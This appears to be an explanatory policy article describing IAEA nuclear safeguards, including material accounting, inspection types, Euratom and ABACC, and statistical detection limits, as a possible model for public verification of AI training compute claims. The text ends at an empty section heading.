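# IAEA safeguards as a model for public verification of AI training compute

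## What are IAEA safeguards, and why are they proposed for AI?

IAEA safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States keep accounts of their own uranium and plutonium, and the agency's inspectors compare those accounts with what they find at reactors, fuel plants and storage sites. Since 2023, AI developers, researchers and officials have proposed a similar system for AI, in which public inspectors would check what developers report about the computing power used to train their largest models.

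### The agency and the treaty

The IAEA has had two jobs since it opened in 1957. It promotes nuclear power and nuclear medicine, and it sends inspectors to make sure that civilian programmes do not feed weapons programmes. The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* puts its staff at 2,500. CNN counted 181 member states in December 2025, 35 of them on the Board of Governors, which decides what to do when a state does not cooperate.

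Under its Statute (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the IAEA applies safeguards to projects it has assisted, to any arrangement between states whose parties ask for them, and to a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. All of these require consent, so an inspector has no right to enter a power station in a country that has signed only the Statute.

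Most countries have to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA because they belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III to accept IAEA safeguards so that other countries don't have to rely on its word. In exchange, these states keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A state that joins today must begin negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months, though some states have taken decades.

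Those talks produce a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The two sides have little to negotiate because these agreements follow a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The state accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Source material is natural uranium, depleted uranium or thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Because the agreement covers only peaceful activities, a state may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuel for a submarine reactor, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency and keeps the agency informed of the total quantity involved.

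In 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have item-specific agreements, under which inspectors check only particular facilities, material or equipment. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements, under which each offers some of its civilian facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are both in this last group, so neither has been subject to the full system that people now propose to copy.

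### What the inspectors are trying to detect

Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 aim for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons, other nuclear explosives or "purposes unknown". They also aim to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

Most of these terms have technical meanings. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material that might be enough for a nuclear explosive, so inspectors do not try to trace every gram. "Timely" means early enough for other governments to react before the material becomes a bomb. "Purposes unknown" means the agency does not have to find a weapons workshop. It is enough that the material has left peaceful use and nobody can show where it went. Inspectors cannot stop a diversion. If safeguards prevent one, they do so by deterrence, since a government that expects to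 be caught may decide not to try.

The IAEA's Board can report a state without proving that it diverted nuclear material. If the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, it may report the state to the other members and to the United Nations Security Council, after giving the state a reasonable chance to reassure it.

The negotiators also wrote protections for the nuclear industry into the model text. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, must avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development, and must guard any commercial secrets its inspectors learn. AI companies would presumably want the same protections.

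Inspections under a comprehensive agreement are of three kinds, which differ in purpose, in reach and in the notice that the agency gives.

| Inspection | What inspectors check | Where they may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The state's initial report on its nuclear material, changes since that report, and material entering or leaving the country | Places where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, points to nuclear material; for shipments, the notified location | One week; 24 hours for shipments |
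| Routine | Whether reports match records; the location, identity, quantity and composition of material; possible causes of discrepancies | Agreed "strategic points" in each facility, and the accounting records | 24 hours for the more sensitive plants and stores; one week elsewhere; some visits unannounced |
| Special | A state's report of an unusual loss or incident, or any matter on which the agency's information is inadequate | Additional places or information, in agreement with the state | As promptly as possible after consultation |

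The agency begins with ad hoc inspections while it establishes what material a country has. The agency and the country then agree on strategic points, the places in a plant where measurements and instruments reveal most about the flow of material. After that, routine inspections replace the ad hoc ones.

Routine IAEA inspection is capped. The maximum for a reactor is one sixth of a person-year of inspection a year. For a larger plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, its weight in kilograms). A plant with 2,500 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive up to 1,500 person-days a year. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium can receive only twice as much inspection. This eases the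 burden on operators of large plants but is less clearly sensible for security, since the same percentage error hides more material in a large plant than in a small one.

Special inspections let the agency go beyond the agreed strategic points, but they are much harder to use than routine inspections. The agency must first consult the state, which must agree to any extra access. If the state objects, the Board can declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to comply, but it cannot send inspectors in by force.

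### The size of the system

The IAEA's statement for 2025 covers 190 states, more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, and nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For 2024 the IAEA reported the same number of states, over 1,300 sites and more than 3,000 activities, so the number of sites rose between the two years while the number of field activities did not.

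*Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an IAEA report, counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. This is one more than the count above because it includes North Korea, where an agreement is formally in force but inspectors have not worked since 2009. Comprehensive agreements with Guinea and Somalia came into force in 2026, according to a European Union statement published by the EEAS, the Union's diplomatic service.

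The IAEA does much of its monitoring without an inspector present. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, over 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images for 2025. In 2023, the IAEA bought 1,768 such images and received data remotely from 165 facilities.

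The IAEA's safeguards workforce is small. When the agency had somewhat over 1,300 sites to cover, an issue of its Bulletin put the safeguards staff at around 870, of whom about 275 were inspectors who regularly went into the field. That is roughly five sites per inspector. The agency adds inspectors slowly. The introductory course lasts six months, and the IAEA reported that eleven people finished it in the year to June 2025.

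Money is also tight. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the IAEA's operational regular budget of €436.1 million. Member states held the total regular budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, although the secretariat had asked for enough to keep up with inflation. The IAEA also receives voluntary contributions, which by its own figures added €28 million to a regular safeguards budget of €162 million in 2023. Across 1,400 sites, the 2026 allotment comes to about €120,000 per site. That figure is somewhat encouraging for anyone proposing a similar body for AI, but it leaves out much of the real cost, which falls on the states and operators who keep the nuclear material accounts.

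### Training compute, and why anyone would check it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on actual work. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If 10,000 chips with that peak speed run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

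Lawmakers have set thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because it is one of the few things about a model that a regulator can state as a number in advance. A developer can forecast it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute has also tended to rise with capability, and it is expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and a developer can improve a finished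 model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. A threshold on training compute therefore needs regular revision, and it may still miss some dangerous models.

This number comes from the developer. Outsiders can estimate it, but the logs needed to check it are on the developer's own machines. Companies have also become reluctant to publish the figure, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute from its technical report in 2023. In the example above, a developer that ran the same chips for the same 90 days but claimed 12% utilisation instead of 40% would report about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

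An honest developer can also report too low a figure for training compute, because it has to decide whether to count abandoned runs, later fine-tuning, or the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Two careful engineers might well disagree by a large factor. Verification would be as useful for enforcing a common counting method as for catching developers who lie.

### Public inspectors and private auditors

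A developer could contract a private auditor to check its compute figures, and for some purposes that may be enough. Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, agrees the scope of the work and has a large say in what becomes public. This arrangement is quick to set up and gives specialists access without waiting for legislation.

A public inspector acts under a law or treaty and answers to a public body, so the developer cannot end the inspection by declining to renew a contract. Under IAEA safeguards, the agency and the state each bear their own costs, and the agency pays for any additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request. The inspectors are not completely independent, since a state may refuse a particular one, but the state cannot hire its own.

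A law can also require a developer to appoint a private auditor, much as company law does for financial accounts. Such an auditor has more standing than a consultant, but much depends on who appoints the auditor and whether the regulator receives the full report. The nuclear model is most directly relevant to inspectors from a government or an international body.

### "An IAEA for AI"

People compared AI to nuclear weapons before the current proposals, but the comparison became part of mainstream political debate in May 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, argued in a post called *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Projects above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require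 audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought tracking compute and energy use could make the idea workable. They also suggested that companies might begin voluntarily and individual countries could follow before any international body existed.

In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and added that only member states could create one. In its final report of September 2024, his advisory body on AI did not recommend such an agency for the time being, but said that states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. Governments returned to the idea of an international body in 2026.

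The phrase has had two meanings from the start. One is a whole agency, with member states, a governing board, a budget and authority over what developers may do. OpenAI's version uses this meaning, and it goes well beyond what the IAEA does. Safeguards inspectors check whether nuclear material is where the state has declared it to be. They do not license reactors, decide how many a country may build or judge whether they are safe to switch on. An agency that could hold back the release of a model would have a power over AI that the IAEA has never had over nuclear energy.

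In its other meaning, the phrase refers to particular verification tools: accounts in a standard form, independent measurements, seals and cameras, and inspections at short notice. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes similar tools for verifying large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, developers would keep enough records to prove how they produced each snapshot, and inspectors would track the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock. These tools don't require a new world body. A national regulator could adopt them for the data centres on its territory, and two governments that distrust each other could write them into an agreement.

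## Who keeps the nuclear accounts, and who checks them?

Each state keeps its own nuclear accounts, and the IAEA checks them. Under paragraph 7 of the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, a state must run a system to account for and control its nuclear material. The agency must verify the system's findings, including by making its own measurements and observations. But under paragraph 31, it must also make "full use" of the state's system and avoid "unnecessary duplication" of its work.

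These duties conflict. An inspector who relies on the state's figures saves time and money but is less likely to find errors in them than one who repeats the state's measurements.

The division between states that keep nuclear accounts and inspectors who check them is older than the NPT. In the 1950s, countries that exported reactors and uranium made buyers promise to use them peacefully, and some exporters sent their own inspectors to check. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how these visits grew into a system of accounts, measurements at the plant and samples analysed in the exporting country. The IAEA's first safeguards system, which its Board approved in January 1961, required a state to maintain an agreed accounting system, send reports and admit inspectors. It covered only smaller reactors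 and their material. INFCIRC/153 applied the same division of work to all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities.

Operators and governments keep the nuclear accounts because the IAEA could not keep them itself. A plant's operator has the scales, the laboratory and the daily records, and the government has legal power over the operator. The IAEA has neither those resources nor that power, and it has about five sites for every field inspector.

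### What the state's system must contain

State accounting systems are built from material balance areas, which are places where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can count what is inside when necessary. An area may be a whole reactor or one part of a larger plant. A state can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can account for the material going in and out without studying the process itself.

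Paragraph 32 lists eight elements that the system should have, as appropriate to the country:

1. Measurements of the material that each area receives, produces, ships, loses and holds.
2. Estimates of how precise and accurate those measurements are.
3. A procedure for reviewing cases where the sender and the receiver of a shipment measure different amounts.
4. A procedure for taking a physical inventory, which means counting and measuring what is actually there.
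5. A way to evaluate material that builds up or disappears without anyone measuring it, such as powder that settles in pipes and filters.
6. Records and reports for each area, showing its stock and every change in it.
7. Checks that people are following the accounting procedures correctly.
8. Procedures for sending reports to the IAEA.

Much of this resembles warehouse record-keeping. The error estimates are less familiar but very important, because no plant can weigh tonnes of uranium exactly and the IAEA needs to know how large an honest mistake could be. The seventh element requires the state to check its own operators before the IAEA checks the state. Operators must also keep their records for at least five years, and their measurements must meet the latest international standards or be equally good.

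INFCIRC/153 lets each government decide which office does all this. In its guide for states on facilitating inspections, the IAEA (2014) expects national systems to vary with the size and complexity of the nuclear programme.

### One shipment, from the plant to the inspector

Suppose a fuel plant sends 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% to a power reactor in the same country. The plant and the reactor are separate material balance areas.

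When the plant ships the 20 tonnes of uranium, its operator records each batch's identity, total weight of uranium and weight of uranium-235 (800 kilograms across all batches), along with the date and destination. The plant's book inventory, which is its last physical inventory adjusted for every change since, falls by 20 tonnes. The operator has no agreement with the IAEA, so its duties come from national law, and it answers to the national authority for these entries.

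The reactor's operator then records the receipt. If the operator measures a different amount from the one shipped, the accounts must show the gap as a shipper/receiver difference. In practice, fuel arrives as finished assemblies, which the operator can count and identify but not take apart and weigh, so the operator usually relies on the shipping plant's figure for the uranium inside.

Next, the national authority turns the operators' records into inventory change reports, one for each area. It must send these to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. If fuel moves on 1 March, the agency may not hear about it until 30 April. From this stage on, the state is answerable, even for the plant's mistakes. If the agency has a question about a report, it asks the state, which must supply any clarification relevant to safeguards.

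IAEA staff enter the reports in the agency's own inventory, where the plant's shipment should match the reactor's receipt. Twice a year the agency sends the state a statement of the book inventory for each area, so that both can see whether their records differ. These checks only compare records, so they will not reveal a false figure if both operators have entered the same one.

The agency therefore also inspects facilities. Inspectors compare reports with records, make independent measurements, check the calibration of instruments and can obtain duplicates of the operator's samples. They may not operate the facility or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask the operator to carry out any operation they need, such as moving a container. State officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them. The state remains responsible for the accounts, and the agency is responsible for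 the conclusion it draws from its inspections.

From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, and within 30 days the state sends the IAEA a material balance report. Its last line is the material unaccounted for, the difference between the amount recorded for the area and the amount the operator measured there. This is rarely zero, and the agency uses statistics to judge whether measurement error could explain it. If the state has reason to suspect a loss above a limit agreed with the agency, it must send a special report without delay.

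When nuclear material is shipped abroad, responsibility for it passes from one government to another. If the shipment exceeds one effective kilogram, the exporting state must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. For uranium enriched to 4%, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 20 tonnes comes to 32 effective kilograms. The exporting state remains responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. A country that the material only passes through has no responsibility for it. The IAEA may measure and seal the shipment before it leaves but may not delay it.

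### Does it pay a state to keep good accounts?

The IAEA decides how often and how closely to inspect each plant, within the caps in INFCIRC/153. It considers the form of the material, the layout of the country's nuclear industry, its nuclear trade and the inspection technology available. Under paragraph 81(b), it also considers how well the state's accounting system works. It looks at how far operators are "functionally independent" of that system, how fully the state has implemented the measures in paragraph 32, how promptly it reports, whether its figures agree with the agency's own measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for.

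A state with good accounts can therefore expect fewer inspections, but the reward is often small. The cap for a reactor is only 50 person-days of inspection a year, so even a perfect national system can't save more than that. The agency pays its own inspectors, so the state and the operator mostly avoid disruption. Good accounts are worth much more at a large plutonium plant, where the cap is many times higher, but the agency also takes the greatest risk by cutting back inspections there.

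The larger worry is that paragraph 81(b) rewards competence rather than honesty. A government that planned to divert plutonium would have good reason to employ good accountants and submit accurate reports on time. A poor country with nothing to hide might report late and attract extra inspections. Agreement with the IAEA's own measurements would be the hardest criterion to fake, but it only works if the agency keeps taking enough measurements. Paragraph 81(b) is a reasonable way to save effort on states that are probably honest, but a poor way to identify them.

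An operator that has lost nuclear material will find it harder to hide the loss if the accounting authority is independent and keeps separate accounts. But many governments both own their nuclear industry and run the accounting authority. In such a country, the operator and the authority are parts of the same government, so their functional independence offers little protection if the government itself decides to cheat.

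### Adding a second inspectorate

Some countries have put a regional body between the operators and the IAEA. The two such bodies are Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) and ABACC (the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials).

| | Purely national system | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | One | The members of the European Union | Argentina and Brazil |
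| Operators report to | The national authority | The European Commission | The national authority, which reports to ABACC |
| Inspectors besides the IAEA's | The state's own, if it has them | The Commission's | Argentines in Brazil and Brazilians in Argentina |
| Accounts reach the IAEA from | The state | The Commission | ABACC |

Euratom's safeguards date from 1958, twelve years before the NPT came into force. The United States was then the largest supplier of nuclear material and would export it to Europe only if it stayed in civilian use and remained traceable. Some governments also saw the system as a way to keep Germany from building nuclear weapons. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, gives this history in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026).

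The European Commission has powers over operators that the IAEA lacks. Operators report to it directly, and their governments have no right to intervene. The Commission consults a government only before an inspector's first assignment in that country. After that, the inspector may have access "at all times" to the places, data and people the job requires. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. No court has jurisdiction over disputes between the IAEA and a state. Safeguards agreements provide for arbitration, which nobody has ever used.

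The Commission can also punish an operator by issuing a warning, withdrawing special benefits, placing the plant under administration or taking the nuclear material away. Mildenstein lists eight such decisions between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and the other placed a German fuel company under administration. Five of the eight operators were in Britain or France, both nuclear-weapon states. Britain has since left Euratom, but the Commission still inspects civilian nuclear material throughout France, whereas the IAEA inspects only certain civilian sites there. Material set aside for defence is exempt.

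The Commission's inspectors mainly check whether operators' declarations are correct. They do not routinely use methods meant to find undeclared activities, such as environmental sampling. A new regulation, in force since July 2025, extends reporting duties to more users of nuclear material and to operators of disposal and decommissioning sites.

When the NPT was introduced, Euratom's members did not want to give up this system or pay for a second, identical one. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) sets out their solution. It follows INFCIRC/153 but has the Community keep the accounts instead of the state. The Commission collects and checks the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and reports to the IAEA each month. The IAEA has to take Euratom's existing inspections into account when deciding how much inspection to do itself.

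Under the protocol to that agreement, IAEA inspectors were to carry out their routine inspections by watching Euratom's inspectors whenever this was enough for the agency's purposes. They could also do other checks agreed in advance, or step in if a check was essential, urgent and unforeseen. The Commission had to give them its working papers from the inspections they attended and reports on the inspections they did not attend. The agency's samples normally came from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom's.

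### What sharing the work saved

At first the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates saved very little by working together. To follow the work of Euratom's inspectors at plants handling natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent just as many of its own. At enrichment plants and those with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two worked in joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, then both IAEA officials, reported in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the agency took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990. They assumed that Euratom took at least as many, and that about half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

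In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to a New Partnership Approach. Under its main rule, "one job, one person", a single inspector from either body would do a task that both needed done, with quality controls so that both could rely on the result. They would also share laboratories, train inspectors together and replace some visits with equipment.

The scheme for ordinary power reactors called for one full check of each reactor's physical inventory and three interim inspections a year. A single inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom could carry out the interim inspections. Euratom's inspectors could install and remove the sealed surveillance units, which had devices that recorded where each unit had been. Staff from both bodies would review the results together in Luxembourg.

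IAEA inspection effort in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. The partnership does not deserve all the credit, as Thorstensen and Chitumbo acknowledge, because two large facilities also shut down. They give separate figures for three fuel plants:

| Plant | Before, person-days a year | After, person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, first plant | 650 | 330 |
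| Mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, second plant | 410 | 290 |
| Low-enriched uranium fuel, Germany | 450 | 65 |

These reductions add up to 825 person-days, a little under half of the total fall. Even this may overstate the partnership's effect, since the first plant was not fully operating at the time. *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* adds that the joint teams had often followed "one job, one person" informally before 1992. Still, the cut at the German plant is hard to explain unless the earlier arrangement was very wasteful. The agency used some of the time it saved to set up safeguards in the former Soviet states.

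### Are the states inspecting themselves?

Euratom belongs to the countries it inspects. Its member states appoint the Commission and pay for it, and they might share an interest in keeping a scandal quiet. If the IAEA accepts Euratom's work in place of its own, a country outside Europe could fairly object that European states are inspecting themselves while everyone else gets international inspectors.

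When Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, presented the partnership to the Board in June 1992, he expected members to accept "a genuine partnership" but not a delegation of the agency's tasks. The agency had to have all the information it needed and be able to reach its own conclusions. On this view, it doesn't much matter who carries the camera into the reactor hall, as long as the IAEA can tell whether anyone has tampered with it and can examine the recordings itself.

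This is a good reply, but it depends on the agency having enough equipment, data and skilled staff to notice if its partner's work is wrong. An agency short of money will be tempted to cut back on these. There is also the political reply that Commission officials do not work for the government whose plants they visit, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to deceive or corrupt a body it controls only jointly with its neighbours.

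One recent case supports both the objection and the reply. IAEA inspectors, using the wider access that the Additional Protocol allows, found undeclared nuclear material in an EU country. The operator had written it off as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was still on the site and badly stored. The IAEA took no enforcement action, and the Commission issued a warning in June 2021. Mildenstein cites this as an example of the two systems complementing each other, which seems right. The case also suggests that Euratom's own checks had missed the problem and that an outside inspectorate was worth keeping.

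A second inspectorate also makes surprise inspections harder. Euratom has to take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections, which come with only 24 to 48 hours' warning, so the Commission keeps inspectors on stand-by. The two bodies still disagree about how short-notice and unannounced inspections should work. Mildenstein also urges caution, on legal grounds, about letting the IAEA do shared jobs without Euratom. Her view deserves attention, but she is a Commission lawyer and would be expected to defend the Commission's role.

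### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and neither had joined the NPT, when they created ABACC. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, they set up a common accounting system and began reciprocal inspections under a joint declaration of November 1990, then established ABACC in July 1991 to run the system. That December they signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which put their nuclear activities under the technical equivalent of comprehensive safeguards. The agreement came into force in 1994, according to ABACC's chronology.

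ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. This partly answers the complaint about self-inspection, because each inspector comes from the country with the most to lose if the other builds a bomb. But reciprocal inspection would provide very little assurance if both governments wanted weapons or agreed to overlook each other's breaches, and other countries would then depend on the IAEA.

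The regional body, ABACC, still has to coordinate with the two national authorities and the IAEA. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records separate meetings with them on carrying out safeguards, as well as the 38th ABACC–IAEA coordination meeting and the regular meetings of the Quadripartite Agreement's liaison committees. ABACC's *Our Work* describes software it built for joint audits with the IAEA, which lets inspectors from both bodies examine an operator's accounting records together during an inspection.

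## How does the IAEA test a state's accounts?

IAEA inspectors check whether a plant's accounts balance and measure a random sample of its containers to see whether the accounts are accurate. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show that nothing has moved. These methods work well for fuel assemblies and other items that inspectors can count, but much less well at large plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, where unintentional measurement errors can be larger than the amount needed for a bomb.

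### The material balance

The main calculation gives the material unaccounted for in one material balance area between two physical inventories, usually a year apart:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

"Receipts" and "shipments" stand here for every increase and decrease, including plutonium that a reactor produces and waste that the operator measures and discards.

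Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,980 kg. Its books say that 520 kg should remain, but the operator measures only 514 kg:

500 + 2,000 − 1,980 − 514 = 6 kg

Six kilograms is most of what a bomb needs, but it may not be missing. The four numbers all come from measurements, and every measurement has some error. Suppose these errors combine to give a standard error of 4 kg. A plant that had lost nothing would then report a figure more than 4 kg from zero about a third of the time.

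According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, its analysts assume that the true figure is zero and test whether measurement error could plausibly explain the reported one. They first choose how often they are willing to raise a false alarm. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm level is 1.645 standard errors, or about 6.6 kg in this example. The plant's 6 kg is just below that level. An honest plant would show an apparent loss of 6 kg or more about 7% of the time.

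The test can also miss a real loss. If exactly 6.6 kg were missing, measurement error would push the reported figure below the alarm level half the time. For inspectors to detect a loss 95% of the time, the loss must be 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level, which is 3.29 standard errors in total, or about 13 kg. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, so this plant could lose enough for a bomb and still have a fair chance of passing the test.

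The agency can improve its chances by accepting more false alarms, as these figures for the same plant show:

| False-alarm rate | Alarm level | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3 kg | 37% | 15.9 kg |
| 5% | 6.6 kg | 64% | 13.2 kg |
| 20% | 3.4 kg | 88% | 9.9 kg |

The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm rate, but critics of the agency want a higher one. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces the 5% rate to an IAEA advisory group in the 1970s and argues that it has become too cautious. He points out that the public has tolerated far more false alarms at airports since the attacks of September 2001. In *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards*, Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy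 Education Center, an American research group, also recommends a rate above 5%.

The comparison with airports is weak because a false alarm there delays a passenger by a few minutes, whereas one at a plutonium plant may stop production and put a government under suspicion. Sokolski counts 65 plants that make nuclear fuel. If each closed one balance a year, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a year, and a 20% rate would produce thirteen. Reporting all thirteen to the agency's Board would be unworkable, but the agency could probably handle that many if it first repeated the measurements quietly.

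Measuring more often helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not with consistent ones. A scale that reads 0.1% too high is wrong in the same direction every time, so its total error grows with the amount of material weighed. A government could also take material slowly. At 0.7 kg a month, it would have a significant quantity within a year, and no single month's figures would look odd. The agency therefore also adds up the material unaccounted for over several periods and looks for a trend. If no one is diverting material and the instruments are good, the gains and losses should roughly balance.

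### How much, and how soon

The IAEA has set a significant quantity for each kind of nuclear material. These quantities allow for losses in manufacture, and they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its goals for timely detection, which Lyman and Sokolski both list, roughly follow these conversion times.

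| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh compounds such as oxide | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

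Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The shipment of 20 tonnes of 4% uranium in the previous section contains 800 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. But the state would have to enrich it much further to make a weapon, so the agency allows itself a year.

Sokolski thinks these goals overstate what inspections can achieve. A government that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb's metal parts before the next one. He concludes that timely detection is impossible for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and also for spent fuel in any country that has a reprocessing plant, where the time needed to convert it for use in a bomb could shrink from months to days. He wants the IAEA to admit that it can only monitor such material, and states to guard it as heavily as they guard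 military stocks.

Sokolski's objection seems right for metal, but less clearly right for oxides. By the agency's own figures, a month is too long for metal. The conversion times leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, and for oxides these steps plus three weeks of conversion could take up most of a month. The conversion times also assume that the state has already built and tested all the necessary factories and made the bomb's other parts. Few diverters would be so well prepared, but the agency chose these assumptions because it could not rule them out.

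Practice varies by country. Lyman notes that the IAEA may relax the timeliness goals where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency now writes a separate safeguards plan for many states and sets the required chance of detection in each one.

### Items and loose material

The accuracy of a plant's material balance depends mainly on what the plant handles. At an ordinary power reactor, the fuel is in sealed assemblies that the operator can identify and count, so the material unaccounted for should be exactly zero. Any other figure means that somebody has made a mistake or removed an assembly, and the IAEA doesn't need statistics to interpret it.

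Bulk plants handle uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder. They include enrichment plants, fuel factories, and reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. Powder sticks to equipment and collects in cracks, and some plutonium leaves with the waste in forms that are hard to measure. So the material unaccounted for at such a plant is almost never zero, and a figure of exactly zero every year would be suspicious.

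The IAEA judges each bulk plant's balance against the uncertainty it expects for plants of that type. Based on operating experience from the 1970s, it expects a standard error of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste. In the example above, the standard error of 4 kg was 0.2% of the plutonium passing through the plant, well below the expected 0.5%. At 0.5%, the standard error would be 10 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses above about 33 kg, or four significant quantities.

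Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 1990 how bad this becomes at a very large plant. His paper, which Lyman summarises, considered a reprocessing plant able to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the size of the one that Japan was later to build at Rokkasho. He used the formula

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × plutonium processed between inventories

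With a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 times the 8 kg "significant quantity" they are looking for. The implied throughput is about 7,500 kg a year, so 8 kg is roughly 0.1% of it.

The agency knew about the problem. It had once used this same formula to set a more modest target for such plants, but it left the target out of its revised inspection criteria of 1991. The omission did not change the formula's result. Some people saw it as a sign that standards were rising, but Lyman suspects that the agency wanted to conceal an embarrassing number.

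### What has improved since 1990?

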